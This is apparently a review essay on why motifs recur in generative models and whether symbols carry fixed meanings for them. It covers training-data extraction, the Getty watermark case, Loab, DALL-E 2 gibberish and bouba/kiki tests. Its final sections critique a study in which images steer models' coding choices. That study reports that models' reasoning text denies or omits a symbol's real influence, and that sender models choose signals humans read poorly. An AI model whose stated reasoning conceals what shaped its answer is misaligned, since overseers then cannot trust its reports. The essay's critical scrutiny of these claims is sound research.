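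That is good evidence that the generator handled these objects poorly, and a plausible reason is that it saw too few of them in training. It doesn't explain why lighthouses in particular came to dominate the loop's images. To test the training-data explanation, researchers could train small generators on collections with 0.1%, 1% and 10% lighthouses, keep the captioner fixed, and compare the late images. They could also count how often each scene turns into each of the others, instead of looking only at the endings. *Saying the Unsaid* (2025) takes a similar approach, running a loop of pictures and descriptions and using changes, such as a cow becoming a pig, to estimate how strongly a system connects two concepts.

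### Copies of training images

A motif can also return because the model has memorized a particular picture. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Carlini and colleagues (2023) searched Stable Diffusion's outputs for copies of its training images. They took the captions of 350,000 images that appeared especially often in the training data and generated 500 images from each caption, varying the starting noise.

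With a normal prompt, different noise gives different compositions. If at least ten of the 500 images generated from a prompt were nearly identical, the researchers flagged the prompt and compared the images with the training picture. They cut both images into tiles and used the largest difference between matching tiles as the distance, so that two unrelated pictures with large black backgrounds wouldn't count as a match.

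The search found 94 copies, and the researchers identified a few more by eye. Most of the originals had at least 100 duplicates in the training data. People were the main subject of more than half the copies, and about one in seven was a logo or poster. The total is tiny compared with the 350,000 captions searched, but it is a lower limit because the search covered only those captions and used a strict definition of a copy. Repetition isn't always necessary. The researchers also extracted three unusual images from Google's Imagen that each occurred only once in the training data.

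Researchers could test the late lighthouses in the same way. Lighthouses copied from one photo should match in small details, such as the position of each window, and not just in their subject and stormy sky. If the small details match, a nearest-neighbor search of the training data would show whether they came from a real picture.

### Images assembled from patches

Copying and inventing are not the only possibilities. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, start from a puzzle. A diffusion model that did its training task perfectly could produce nothing except its training images. Given a noisy image $x_t$, its best estimate of the clean image is a weighted average of all the training images $x_i$:

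$$\hat{x} = \sum_i w_i x_i, \qquad w_i \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x_t - \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, x_i \rVert^2}{2(1-\bar\alpha_t)}\right)$$

Training images that resemble the noisy image get larger weights in the average. As the noise disappears, one weight approaches 1 and the rest approach 0, so the average approaches a copy of a single training image.

Kamb and Ganguli argue that convolutional networks don't simply reproduce their training images because they can't compute the formula that would make them do so. Each output pixel depends only on a limited neighborhood, and the same filters apply everywhere in the image. They therefore changed the formula to compare only the patch around each pixel with patches from anywhere in the training images. Neighboring pixels can then follow different training images, producing a mosaic whose small regions all resemble parts of those images, even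 though the whole picture is new.

The formula predicts a specific image for each sample of starting noise, so the researchers could compare its predictions with the outputs of trained networks pixel by pixel. For small convolutional models, it explained a median of 94% to 96% of the variation on four collections of small images. It also predicted mistakes such as trousers with three legs, which happen because no patch is large enough to show how many legs there are.

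The median was about 77% on one of the collections for a network with attention, which connects distant parts of an image. Large text-to-image models rely heavily on attention and learn from captions, so the theory explains them only partly at best. But it shows how a small motif can keep returning without any part of the network representing the whole motif. The rounded top of a heart could come from a patch, while the network has to coordinate a much larger area to produce a recognizable lighthouse with its rocks, waves and sky.

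### Watermarks in generated pictures

Early versions of Stable Diffusion sometimes put the watermark of the photo agency Getty Images, or of its service iStock, on the pictures they generated. These watermarks are symbols in the strict sense because, by convention, they identify who supplied a photo, which makes them false on a generated picture.

Getty sued the developer, Stability AI, which led to the High Court's judgment in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025). According to Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI*, Stability didn't deny copying images from Getty's library during development, so the source of the watermarks is much clearer than the source of the lighthouses. Mishcon de Reya reports that Stability also accepted that its model could produce such marks but disputed the prompts in Getty's experiments. That objection matters for research too, because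 a watermark produced by a prompt that repeats the caption of a Getty photo is poor evidence of how often the mark appears on other pictures.

The judge found limited trademark infringement. CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI* lists the 1.x versions of the model as infringing the iStock marks and version 2.1 as infringing the Getty Images marks. The court found no infringement for SDXL and version 1.6, because there was no evidence that anyone in the UK had generated watermarked images with them outside the experiments. This finding doesn't establish that those models had learned nothing about watermarks.

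Orrick's *Pixels at Dawn* (2025) explains that the court considered the iStock mark in certain outputs identical to the registered one, but found the lettering of the Getty mark too altered to qualify. Imperfect letters suggest that the model was not copying a whole photo, and we would expect them in a picture assembled in patches. But Stable Diffusion also works on a compressed image, and compression alone could damage small letters. Passing a real watermarked photo through the model's encoder and decoder, without generating anything, would show how much damage compression causes.

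The court rejected Getty's claim that the model itself was an infringing copy. Mondaq's *Getty Images v. Stability AI* reports that on 16 December 2025 the judge let Getty appeal on this point but refused to let Stability appeal on the trademarks. Lewis Silkin's *The Manchester Creative Industries AI Summit* (2026) says the Court of Appeal will probably not decide until 2027.

### A copyright tag that meant "horse"

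Classifiers don't generate images, but they can use watermarks to recognize what a photo shows. Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, examined a classifier that recognized horses in a standard photo collection. It was an older type of system than a deep neural network and combined statistics about small regions of an image. About a fifth of the horse photos had a copyright tag in a corner that pointed to an archive of horse photography.

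For each photo, the researchers divided the classifier's score for "horse" among the pixels, so that the contributions $R_i$ approximately add up to the score $f(x)$:

$$\sum_i R_i \approx f(x)$$

These contributions can be drawn as a heatmap. Looking through thousands of heatmaps would be slow, and a person might miss a pattern that affects only some photos. The researchers therefore shrank the heatmaps to the same size and grouped similar ones automatically. They found four groups for horses. The high contributions lay on the horse and rider in one group, on hurdles and other surroundings in another, and on the tag in the remaining two, one for landscape photos and one for portrait photos.

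Like the 12 groups of final captions, these groups only suggest what is going on. Lapuschkin and colleagues went further and changed the photos. The classifier no longer recognized the horse in a photo after they removed the tag, and it labeled a picture of a sports car "horse" after they added the tag. A deep network with almost the same accuracy on horses didn't rely on the tag, so the classifier's reliance on it couldn't be detected from the accuracy score.

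The classifier had connected the tag with horses but not with ownership, which is what the tag means to people. The mistake was reasonable, since the tag did predict a horse in these photos. The method works well for a mark that stays in one corner. If the tag had moved around, the heatmaps that highlighted it might have differed too much to form a group.

### Loab

The most famous recurring figure in generated images is a woman called Loab. The artist Steph Maj Swanson, who posts as Supercomposite, described her on Twitter in September 2022. Swanson had been using prompts with negative weights to generate the opposite of what the prompts described. The opposite of "Brando" was a logo with a skyline and meaningless lettering. Swanson then prompted for the opposite of that logo and got several pictures of the same distressed older woman with red cheeks.

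Swanson then used the generator to combine one of these pictures with other images, and kept combining the results. She reported that the woman kept returning, even after disappearing for generations of images, and that many of the pictures were gruesome. Swanson suggested that something about the woman was close to violent imagery in the model's learned representations.

The posts show that a generator produced a recognizable face several times and that the face carried over into many combined images, but not how often this happened. Swanson didn't name the model or publish every output with its settings, so nobody else could repeat the process or find out how many combinations produced images without the woman.

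Ordinary features of the process could explain a good deal. In a diffusion model with guidance, one way to implement a negative prompt is

$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon(x_t, \varnothing) - \gamma\left[\epsilon(x_t, c) - \epsilon(x_t, \varnothing)\right]$$

This formula pushes each noisy image in one particular direction, away from the prompt, whereas a person asked for "anything but this logo" has endless choices. Similar results from different seeds would therefore not be very surprising. It is unknown whether Swanson's tool used this formula.

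The face's survival in later images is even less surprising, because the generator received a picture of the woman as input. Unlike the captions in the lighthouse loop, an input image can pass on facial details that nobody has put into words. Some of these details might persist when a viewer no longer notices the face, and become visible again after the image is combined with another. Distressed faces are probably more common in horror images than in cheerful ones, so any equally distressed face might also lead to violent images.

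The deciding control would be to repeat the process with, say, 20 other faces from the same generator, including other distressed older women and other results of negative prompts. Researchers would combine each face with the images that were combined with Loab, using the same seeds, settings and number of generations, and keep every output. Raters would count how often the starting face came back and how often the images were violent, without being told which face each series started from.

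If Loab returned in 40% of the late images and the other faces in 38%, her persistence would come from the way the tool combines images. If the other faces returned in only 5%, there would be something specific to Loab to explain. The same comparison is needed for the rate of violent images, especially with the other distressed women, because a face could be unusually persistent without any special connection to violence.

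## Whether a symbol has a fixed meaning for a model

A face like Loab's that keeps reappearing, or a heart that regularly changes what a model does, can seem to mean something to the model. The argument for this is that the model responds to the symbol in a regular way and that the response stays the same when the context changes.

A model's response to a symbol can seem regular when it isn't. Someone who tries hundreds of symbols and reports the most striking result will seem to have found a rule even if chance produced it. A response can also stay the same in every context because it doesn't depend on the symbol at all, as when a model gives the same answer for every picture.

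Even a regular and specific response to a symbol isn't meaning in the ordinary sense. The horse classifier responded reliably to a copyright tag, but the tag doesn't mean "horse". Meanings also change with context. A heart is a suit on a playing card and a sign of approval under a social media post. So a changed response is compatible with meaning if the new context explains the change.

### Nonsense words that produced birds

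Daras and Dimakis (2022) claimed in *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2* that the gibberish OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 drew in place of writing wasn't random, and the claim was widely shared. They asked the model for a picture of two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles, and typed the nonsense from the picture back in. "Vicootes" produced images of vegetables, and "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced images of birds. They found another string, "Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons", that produced images of insects. When they joined the bird string and the insect string with the word "eating", some of the images showed birds eating insects.

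The paper reports that the insect string produced insects in only about half of the images, and mostly other animals in the rest. In some styles, the bird string produced flying insects. Much of the gibberish did not work, and the researchers tried different images and pieces of text until they found strings that did. Daras and Dimakis later presented the work at a NeurIPS workshop.

DALL-E 2 draws something for every input, so anyone who tries enough strings will find a few whose pictures share a subject. Judging the claim requires knowing how often random strings of the same length produce birds or insects. If nonsense often produces animals anyway, a string that gives half insects and half other animals is not very surprising. Daras and Dimakis also interpreted the results generously. The farmers' prompt didn't mention birds, but they suggested that the farmers might be discussing birds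 that bothered their vegetables, and almost anything found on a farm would have fit just as well. A stricter test would be to show people the pictures from each string and have them guess which of several prompts the string came from.

HotHardware's *An Image Generation AI Created Its Own Secret Language* describes attempts by the research analyst Benjamin Hilton to reproduce the effect in other contexts. Adding "3D render" to the insect string produced sea-related things, and adding "cartoons" produced grandmothers. He conceded that "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced birds every time. Daras replied that the vocabulary seemed robust in easy prompts but not in hard ones. He thereby gave up much of the claim that it is a vocabulary, since speakers can use a word in sentences they have never heard. The remaining claim that at least one nonsense string had a surprisingly stable effect is credible.

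The most likely explanation is that these strings share fragments with real words, since the text encoder receives an unfamiliar word as several short tokens. The Conversation's *Do AI systems really have their own secret language?* points out that "Apoploe" resembles Apodidae, the scientific name of a family of birds. *DALL·E 2's Emergent Vocabulary* reports a suggestion that "apo" and "plo" might be common in Latin bird names. The fragments of the insect string might come from words for insects about half the time and from words for other animals otherwise, which would explain its mixed results. Shared fragments would also explain why the encoder might give the bird string a vector close to the one for "bird", as Daras and Dimakis guess it does.

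Nobody has confirmed this explanation. The Conversation notes that removing single characters changed the pictures in specific ways, and that the strings didn't always combine sensibly. But removing a letter can change how the rest of the word splits, so the first observation isn't strong evidence against the fragment explanation. A direct test would compare strings that have the same fragments in a different order with strings that look similar to the original to a person but split differently. If the fragments are responsible, only the reordered strings should still produce birds.

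DALL-E 2 could also misinterpret ordinary words. *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double* (2022) describes prompts in which the model drew one noun as two things at once. This happened in 11 of 12 images for "A bat is flying over a baseball stadium" and in all 12 for "A fan at a hot sports event". Inconsistent behavior in context therefore isn't enough to distinguish nonsense from real words. But "bat" has two meanings in English, and the mention of baseball explains why the model might draw both, whereas nothing in the insect string or the word "cartoons" explains the grandmothers.

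### Bouba and kiki

Psychologists run a better-controlled test using nonsense words. When shown a rounded shape and a spiky one, the vast majority of people call the rounded one "bouba" and the spiky one "kiki". Neither word has a conventional meaning, so people must be relying on some other link between the words and the shapes.

Alper and Averbuch-Elor (2023), in *Kiki or Bouba?*, looked for this link in CLIP and Stable Diffusion. They made 324 words such as "kitaki" from letters whose sounds people associate with sharpness and 324 words such as "bodubo" from letters associated with roundness. They then took CLIP's text vectors for ten adjectives like "spiky" and ten like "round", all scaled to length 1, and computed the direction from round to sharp:

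$$w = \sum_{a \in \text{sharp}} \hat{v}_a - \sum_{a \in \text{round}} \hat{v}_a, \qquad \gamma = \hat{v} \cdot \frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

A higher $\gamma$ means that a word is closer to the sharp end. For CLIP, $\hat{v}$ is the text vector of the nonsense word. For Stable Diffusion, $\hat{v}$ comes from CLIP's vectors for images generated from that word. There was strong evidence in both models that words with sharp-sounding letters scored higher.

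*What does Kiki look like?* (2024) objects that CLIP's part of this test contains no pictures. If English words for round things tend to contain certain letters, a text encoder could learn that pattern without connecting the letters to any shape. Kouwenhoven, Shahrasbi and Verhoef (2025), in *Cross-modal Associations in Vision and Language Models*, cite a replication by Iida and Funakura that found no such effect in Japanese models, although Japanese speakers show it very strongly. Several Japanese words for chubby or puffy things begin with "p", a letter that the scoring treats as sharp. This fits the idea that the method detects the spelling patterns of a particular language. The Stable Diffusion results are harder to dismiss because the nonsense word did affect a picture, but the text encoder could have passed on the same spelling patterns.

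Tests with pictures have given weaker results. *What does Kiki look like?* reports no effect in two older models, BLIP2 and ViLT, and mixed results for CLIP and GPT-4o. CLIP and GPT-4o both tended to choose the expected syllable for a shape, but GPT-4o's preference was not significant with two-syllable words.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested two versions of CLIP on 17 pairs of shapes, each with one round shape and one spiky one. They made some of the pairs by connecting random points with curves for the round shape and straight lines for the spiky one. They took the label CLIP gave the highest probability for each shape, and counted a pair as correct only if the round shape got a round-sounding word and the spiky shape a sharp-sounding one. Guessing would get 25% of the pairs right. The models got roughly 80% right with English adjectives as labels, but were mostly at chance with nonsense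 words.

This scoring could miss a weak association. Suppose "bouba" has a similarity of 0.26 with the round shape and 0.25 with the spiky one, while "kiki" has 0.22 and 0.23. "Bouba" wins for both shapes and the pair counts as wrong, although each word is closer to the expected shape. A measure that removes the model's general preference for a word is

$$I = [s(\text{bouba}, \text{round}) - s(\text{bouba}, \text{spiky})] - [s(\text{kiki}, \text{round}) - s(\text{kiki}, \text{spiky})]$$

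which is 0.01 − (−0.01), or 0.02, in the example. The problem may well be real here, because the models mostly chose a few favorite labels whatever the shape. To be fair to Kouwenhoven and colleagues, they used the top label because earlier work had found a small effect that way and none with all the probabilities.

They also put the two shapes side by side and used Grad-CAM, which estimates how much each region of an image contributes to its similarity with a text. Neither model reliably gave more weight to the expected shape for both words of a pair such as "bouba" and "kiki". English speakers in an earlier study did far better. One model favored round shapes even for English adjectives for sharp shapes, so its failure with nonsense words is not very informative. The other model's failure is better evidence because it passed the check with adjectives. The comparison with people is also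 flawed because they heard the words, while CLIP received written tokens.

The 2023 and 2025 results can both be right. CLIP's text vector for a nonsense word may lean slightly toward "spiky", but not enough for CLIP to choose that word for a spiky drawing. The association would then show up consistently in one test but not the other, whereas people show it in many versions of the experiment.

### A heart and a coding problem

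*A Heart Means Recursion* reports much larger effects, for symbols that do have conventional meanings. Tartaglini and colleagues asked three vision-language models to write a function that lists the values in a binary tree, a data structure in which each node has up to two branches. A valid function can be recursive, calling itself on each branch, or iterative, using a loop. The researchers began the prompt with a picture of a colored shape and told the model to look at it and choose one of the two strategies.

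They used 24 shapes in 12 colors, which makes 288 symbols, and collected 20 solutions for each. The steering effect is the change in the share of recursive solutions compared with a prompt without a picture:

$$\Delta = P(\text{recursion} \mid \text{image}) - P(\text{recursion})$$

Without a picture, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 never used recursion, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro used it 40% of the time. When shown a red heart, Claude and GPT-5.4 used recursion every time. Across all colors, hearts raised the rate by an average of 79 percentage points in Claude and 54 in GPT-5.4. Triangles raised Claude's rate more, by 83 points. Gemini's rate shifted most, by about 50 points, for particular combinations of color and shape, such as a yellow checkmark, a pink plus and a cyan spiral.

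### How many shifts chance would produce

With 288 symbols and only 20 answers each, some symbols will appear to have an effect by chance even if none of them does. Chance can't explain the red heart's effect on Claude and GPT-5.4. A model that uses recursion in 0 of 20 answers could have a true rate as high as 14%. Even at that rate, the probability of 20 recursive answers in a row is about 7 in a billion billion, and it remains negligible after accounting for all 288 symbols.

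Gemini is different because its baseline is 40%. Suppose a symbol has no effect, and let $K$ be the number of recursive solutions among 20. We expect 8, but $K$ will often be a few higher or lower. The researchers later count a symbol as steering if the rate shifts by at least 0.10 in either direction. The chance that an inert symbol passes is

$$P(K \le 6) + P(K \ge 10) \approx 0.25 + 0.24 = 0.49$$

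So about half of inert symbols would count as steering. The baseline is also uncertain. If it too was estimated from 20 answers, and the true rate was 30% or 50%, about 65% of inert symbols would count as steering.

The symbols with the largest shifts need a similar check. An inert symbol has a probability of about 0.0065 of getting 14 or more recursive solutions, so we would expect nearly two such symbols among 288 inert ones. The largest shift among them would typically be about +0.3. Gemini's top symbols reached +0.5. If the baseline is exactly 40%, a shift that large would appear among 288 inert symbols in only about one in 700 such experiments, so Gemini probably does respond to some symbols. But a list of its top symbols will exaggerate their effects, because symbols whose shifts were inflated by chance are more likely to make the list. Choosing the top symbols from half of the answers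 and measuring their effects in the other half would avoid this bias.

### Captions, noise and photographs

To test whether words for a symbol would have the same effect as a picture of it, Tartaglini and colleagues replaced each picture with a caption such as "An image of a pink heart", repeated until it took up about as many tokens as the picture. The effects of the captions and pictures correlated at only −0.05 for Claude, 0.17 for GPT-5.4 and 0.31 for Gemini. A picture's effect evidently doesn't come only from what its caption says, although a caption repeated many times is an odd input, and a single one might work differently.

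Five images of random noise and 20 photos of animals had no effect on Claude or GPT-5.4, and slightly reduced recursion in Gemini. The prompt without a picture asked for the model's "personal preference", while the prompts with pictures told it to look at an image. If this difference in wording had caused the shifts, the noise images should have caused them too.

The paper's main chart compares the average for noise with the average for each model's top three symbols. That favors the symbols, since the best three of 288 will beat an average even if no symbol has any effect. Claude's average of +0.79 for hearts of all colors is a better comparison, though someone still chose hearts after seeing the results. Noise wasn't always neutral either, since it strongly shifted Claude toward iteration on coding problems that Claude normally solves with recursion.

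### The same symbol in another context

The effect persisted under some changes of context but not others. Each number in the table is the correlation between the effects in the main experiment and the results of another test. For the two changes of wording, the researchers first averaged each shape's effect over its 12 colors, which removes much of the random variation. The other rows compare individual symbols.

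| Test compared with the main experiment | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt in other words | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| Prompt in another order | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Picture present but not mentioned | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Model's interpretation of the symbol | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.31 |

The correlations in the first two rows are good evidence that the shapes have real effects, including in Gemini, because chance variation wouldn't repeat across prompts. But when the prompt asked for "either" strategy without words like "choose" or "select", the effect nearly disappeared in Claude and GPT-5.4. A heart seems to affect these two models mainly when the prompt presents the strategy as an open choice.

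When the prompt didn't mention the picture, the top symbols still raised the recursion rate by up to 100 points in Claude, 60 in Gemini and 50 in GPT-5.4. This is the cleanest comparison in the study, because the prompt's wording is the same with and without a picture. However, the top symbols here were mostly different from those that raised the rate when the prompt mentioned the picture.

Placing the picture after the coding problem instead of before it made branching arrows and spirals the strongest symbols for Claude and GPT-5.4. The researchers suggest this may be because the model can process the picture in light of the task only if the task comes first. Rotating hearts and triangles away from their usual orientation often weakened their effect. Small and medium symbols in the bottom right corner had less effect on Claude than centered ones.

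The same symbols shifted other choices on other tasks. Hearts moved all three models toward poetic rather than professional writing, and made Claude more verbose. Triangles could change a preference from "four" to "three", and circles moved Claude and Gemini toward a ring buffer, a data structure that programmers usually draw as a circle. These shifts seem to come from ordinary associations between the symbol and one of the options. When the options were random strings such as "5lxo6q" and "9t84az", the symbols didn't shift Claude or Gemini and shifted GPT-5.4 on only three of nine pairs.

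That control is the best sign that the content of the options matters. Some of the ordinary pairs are doubtful because noise also shifted them strongly, but the pattern resembles the associations in CLIP's neurons, where one unit responded to both piggy banks and "$$$", more than a fixed definition. A heart has several associations, and its effect depends on the options and on where the picture is, so "recursion" describes only what the heart did in one arrangement of one kind of task.

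### What the models report

The researchers also asked each model directly whether a symbol suggested recursion or iteration. The answers correlated only weakly with the symbol's effect on the model's code (0.22 to 0.31). For example, Claude always said that a branching arrow suggested recursion, but the arrow in the paper's example had no effect on its code. It said that a plain triangle suggested iteration, yet the triangle made it use recursion every time. Claude's answers about hearts did match its behavior. It explained that programmers joke about love being recursive.

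Random variation lowers such correlations. If half of the differences between Gemini's symbols came from chance, a true correlation of 0.41 would show up as about 0.29, because

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{0.5}$$

This can't account for much of the mismatch in Claude, where many effects were very large. But asking a model what a picture suggests is different from asking how the picture would affect its code. A model could take a branching arrow to suggest recursion and still prefer a loop for this problem. To test self-knowledge, one could ask a model to predict how often it would use recursion with each picture in the prompt.

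More dramatic figures come from the reasoning text that Gemini and GPT-5.4, but not Claude, returned with their answers. A program searched this text for phrases that treat the symbol as relevant or dismiss it.

| What the reasoning text does | Gemini, steering symbols | Gemini, other symbols | GPT-5.4, steering symbols | GPT-5.4, other symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the symbol as relevant | 25.0% | 19.3% | 50.4% | 74.7% |
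| Dismisses the symbol | 71.5% | 77.9% | 16.9% | 15.7% |
| Doesn't mention it | 3.5% | 2.8% | 32.7% | 9.6% |

Tartaglini and colleagues conclude from the 71.5% that Gemini's reasoning usually includes a false statement that the symbol has no influence. But "steering" here means a shift of at least 0.10, which about half of inert symbols would show, and for those symbols the statement would be true.

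A rough correction is possible if the shifts in this analysis rest on 20 answers each. About 74% of Gemini's 2,880 texts belong to symbols that passed the threshold. If $q$ is the share of symbols with a real effect, and all of those pass, then

$$0.74 = q + 0.49\,(1 - q) \quad\Rightarrow\quad q \approx 0.49$$

About a third of the texts in the "steering" column would then come from inert symbols. The dismissal rate for symbols with a real effect would be about 68%, close to the published figure.

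But 2,880 texts are exactly ten per symbol. If the shifts also came from ten answers, a symbol would fall below the threshold only with exactly four recursive solutions, and an inert symbol would pass 75% of the time. That is almost exactly the 74% that passed in the data, so passing would be practically no evidence that a symbol had an effect. The published shifts don't show whether there were 10 or 20 answers per symbol. Some of them, such as +0.34, aren't possible with a 40% baseline and either number of complete answers, so the number of usable answers probably varied. The paper also gives +0.50 for a cyan spiral in its main results but +0.34 for one in its table of reasoning texts, which suggests that the two analyses used slightly different data.

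A symbol that raises recursion from 40% to 50% may have changed only one answer in ten, so a text that calls the picture irrelevant may be accurate in the other nine. Collecting more answers wouldn't solve this problem. The program also counted some texts as dismissing the symbol when they only described it.

For GPT-5.4, chance is less of a concern, because its baseline was zero and only 9% of its texts belonged to steering symbols. The paper treats the 74.7% as false claims of influence. But a model that never uses recursion can't show a shift toward iteration. In one example, GPT-5.4 took a pink X to mean that recursion might not be allowed, and chose iteration. The X may have been a reason for its choice, even though it would probably have chosen iteration anyway. A task with a baseline near 50% would let the researchers measure shifts in both directions, if they collected enough answers.

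The best evidence for unreported influence comes from the experiment in which the prompt didn't mention the picture. None of GPT-5.4's reasoning texts mentioned it either, although some symbols raised its recursion rate by as much as 50 points. For Gemini, the main text gives 52.3% as the share of texts that don't mention a picture even when it has an effect. The appendix gives 35.5% for steering symbols and 16.9% for the others. These add up to almost exactly 52.3%, so that figure seems to include symbols that had no measurable effect. The 35.5% also depends on the same threshold of 0.10.

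### What models send and what people understand

If a heart meant recursion to Claude the way a word does, Claude should be able to use it to communicate. In the experiment, each model acted as a sender and chose a symbol to get another copy of the same model to use a given strategy. The sender had up to 20 attempts, and after each one it learned how the receiver had solved the problem in ten tries.

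To suggest recursion, Claude mostly sent spirals, infinity signs and arrows rather than the hearts and triangles that had affected it most. It still succeeded after 5.2 attempts on average, compared with 1.3 for Gemini and 14.0 for GPT-5.4. The paper describes this mismatch as a gap between how models generate visual meaning and how they interpret it. But spirals and branching arrows strongly affected Claude and GPT-5.4 when the picture came after the problem, so the senders' choices may reflect real associations in the models that show up only in some contexts.

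To test whether humans understand the symbols, a study asked seven people whether a picture went better with recursion or iteration. For the symbols with the strongest effects, only about 36% of their answers matched the direction of the effect, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They matched hearts with recursion only about a third of the time. The match rate was higher, at about 67%, for symbols that the senders had chosen.

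Only three of the seven people saw the symbols that senders had chosen, and the other four saw free drawings. The scores for the top recursion symbols were 44.4% for Gemini, 38.9% for Claude and 33.3% for GPT-5.4, which would fit 8, 7 and 6 correct answers out of 18. If so, each model is one answer apart from the next, and someone guessing would get six or fewer right 12% of the time.

The researchers also report that symbols became less legible to people as senders adapted to their receivers. People's accuracy on recursion and iteration fell from 66.7% for first attempts to 44.4% for final ones. But the researchers compared failed first attempts with successful final ones, which excluded every game in which the first symbol worked. Excluding symbols that both people and models understood immediately could explain some of the decline.

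Models agreed with each other somewhat more than people agreed with them. Averaged over colors, the effects of the 24 shapes correlated at 0.67 between Claude and GPT-5.4, and at 0.75 between Gemini and Google's open model Gemma. The researchers suggest that similar training data could have taught the models the same associations. Counting how often hearts and recursion occur together in public image and text collections could test this. A convention also requires that the people who share it use the sign to tell each other something, and the senders rarely used hearts for recursion.
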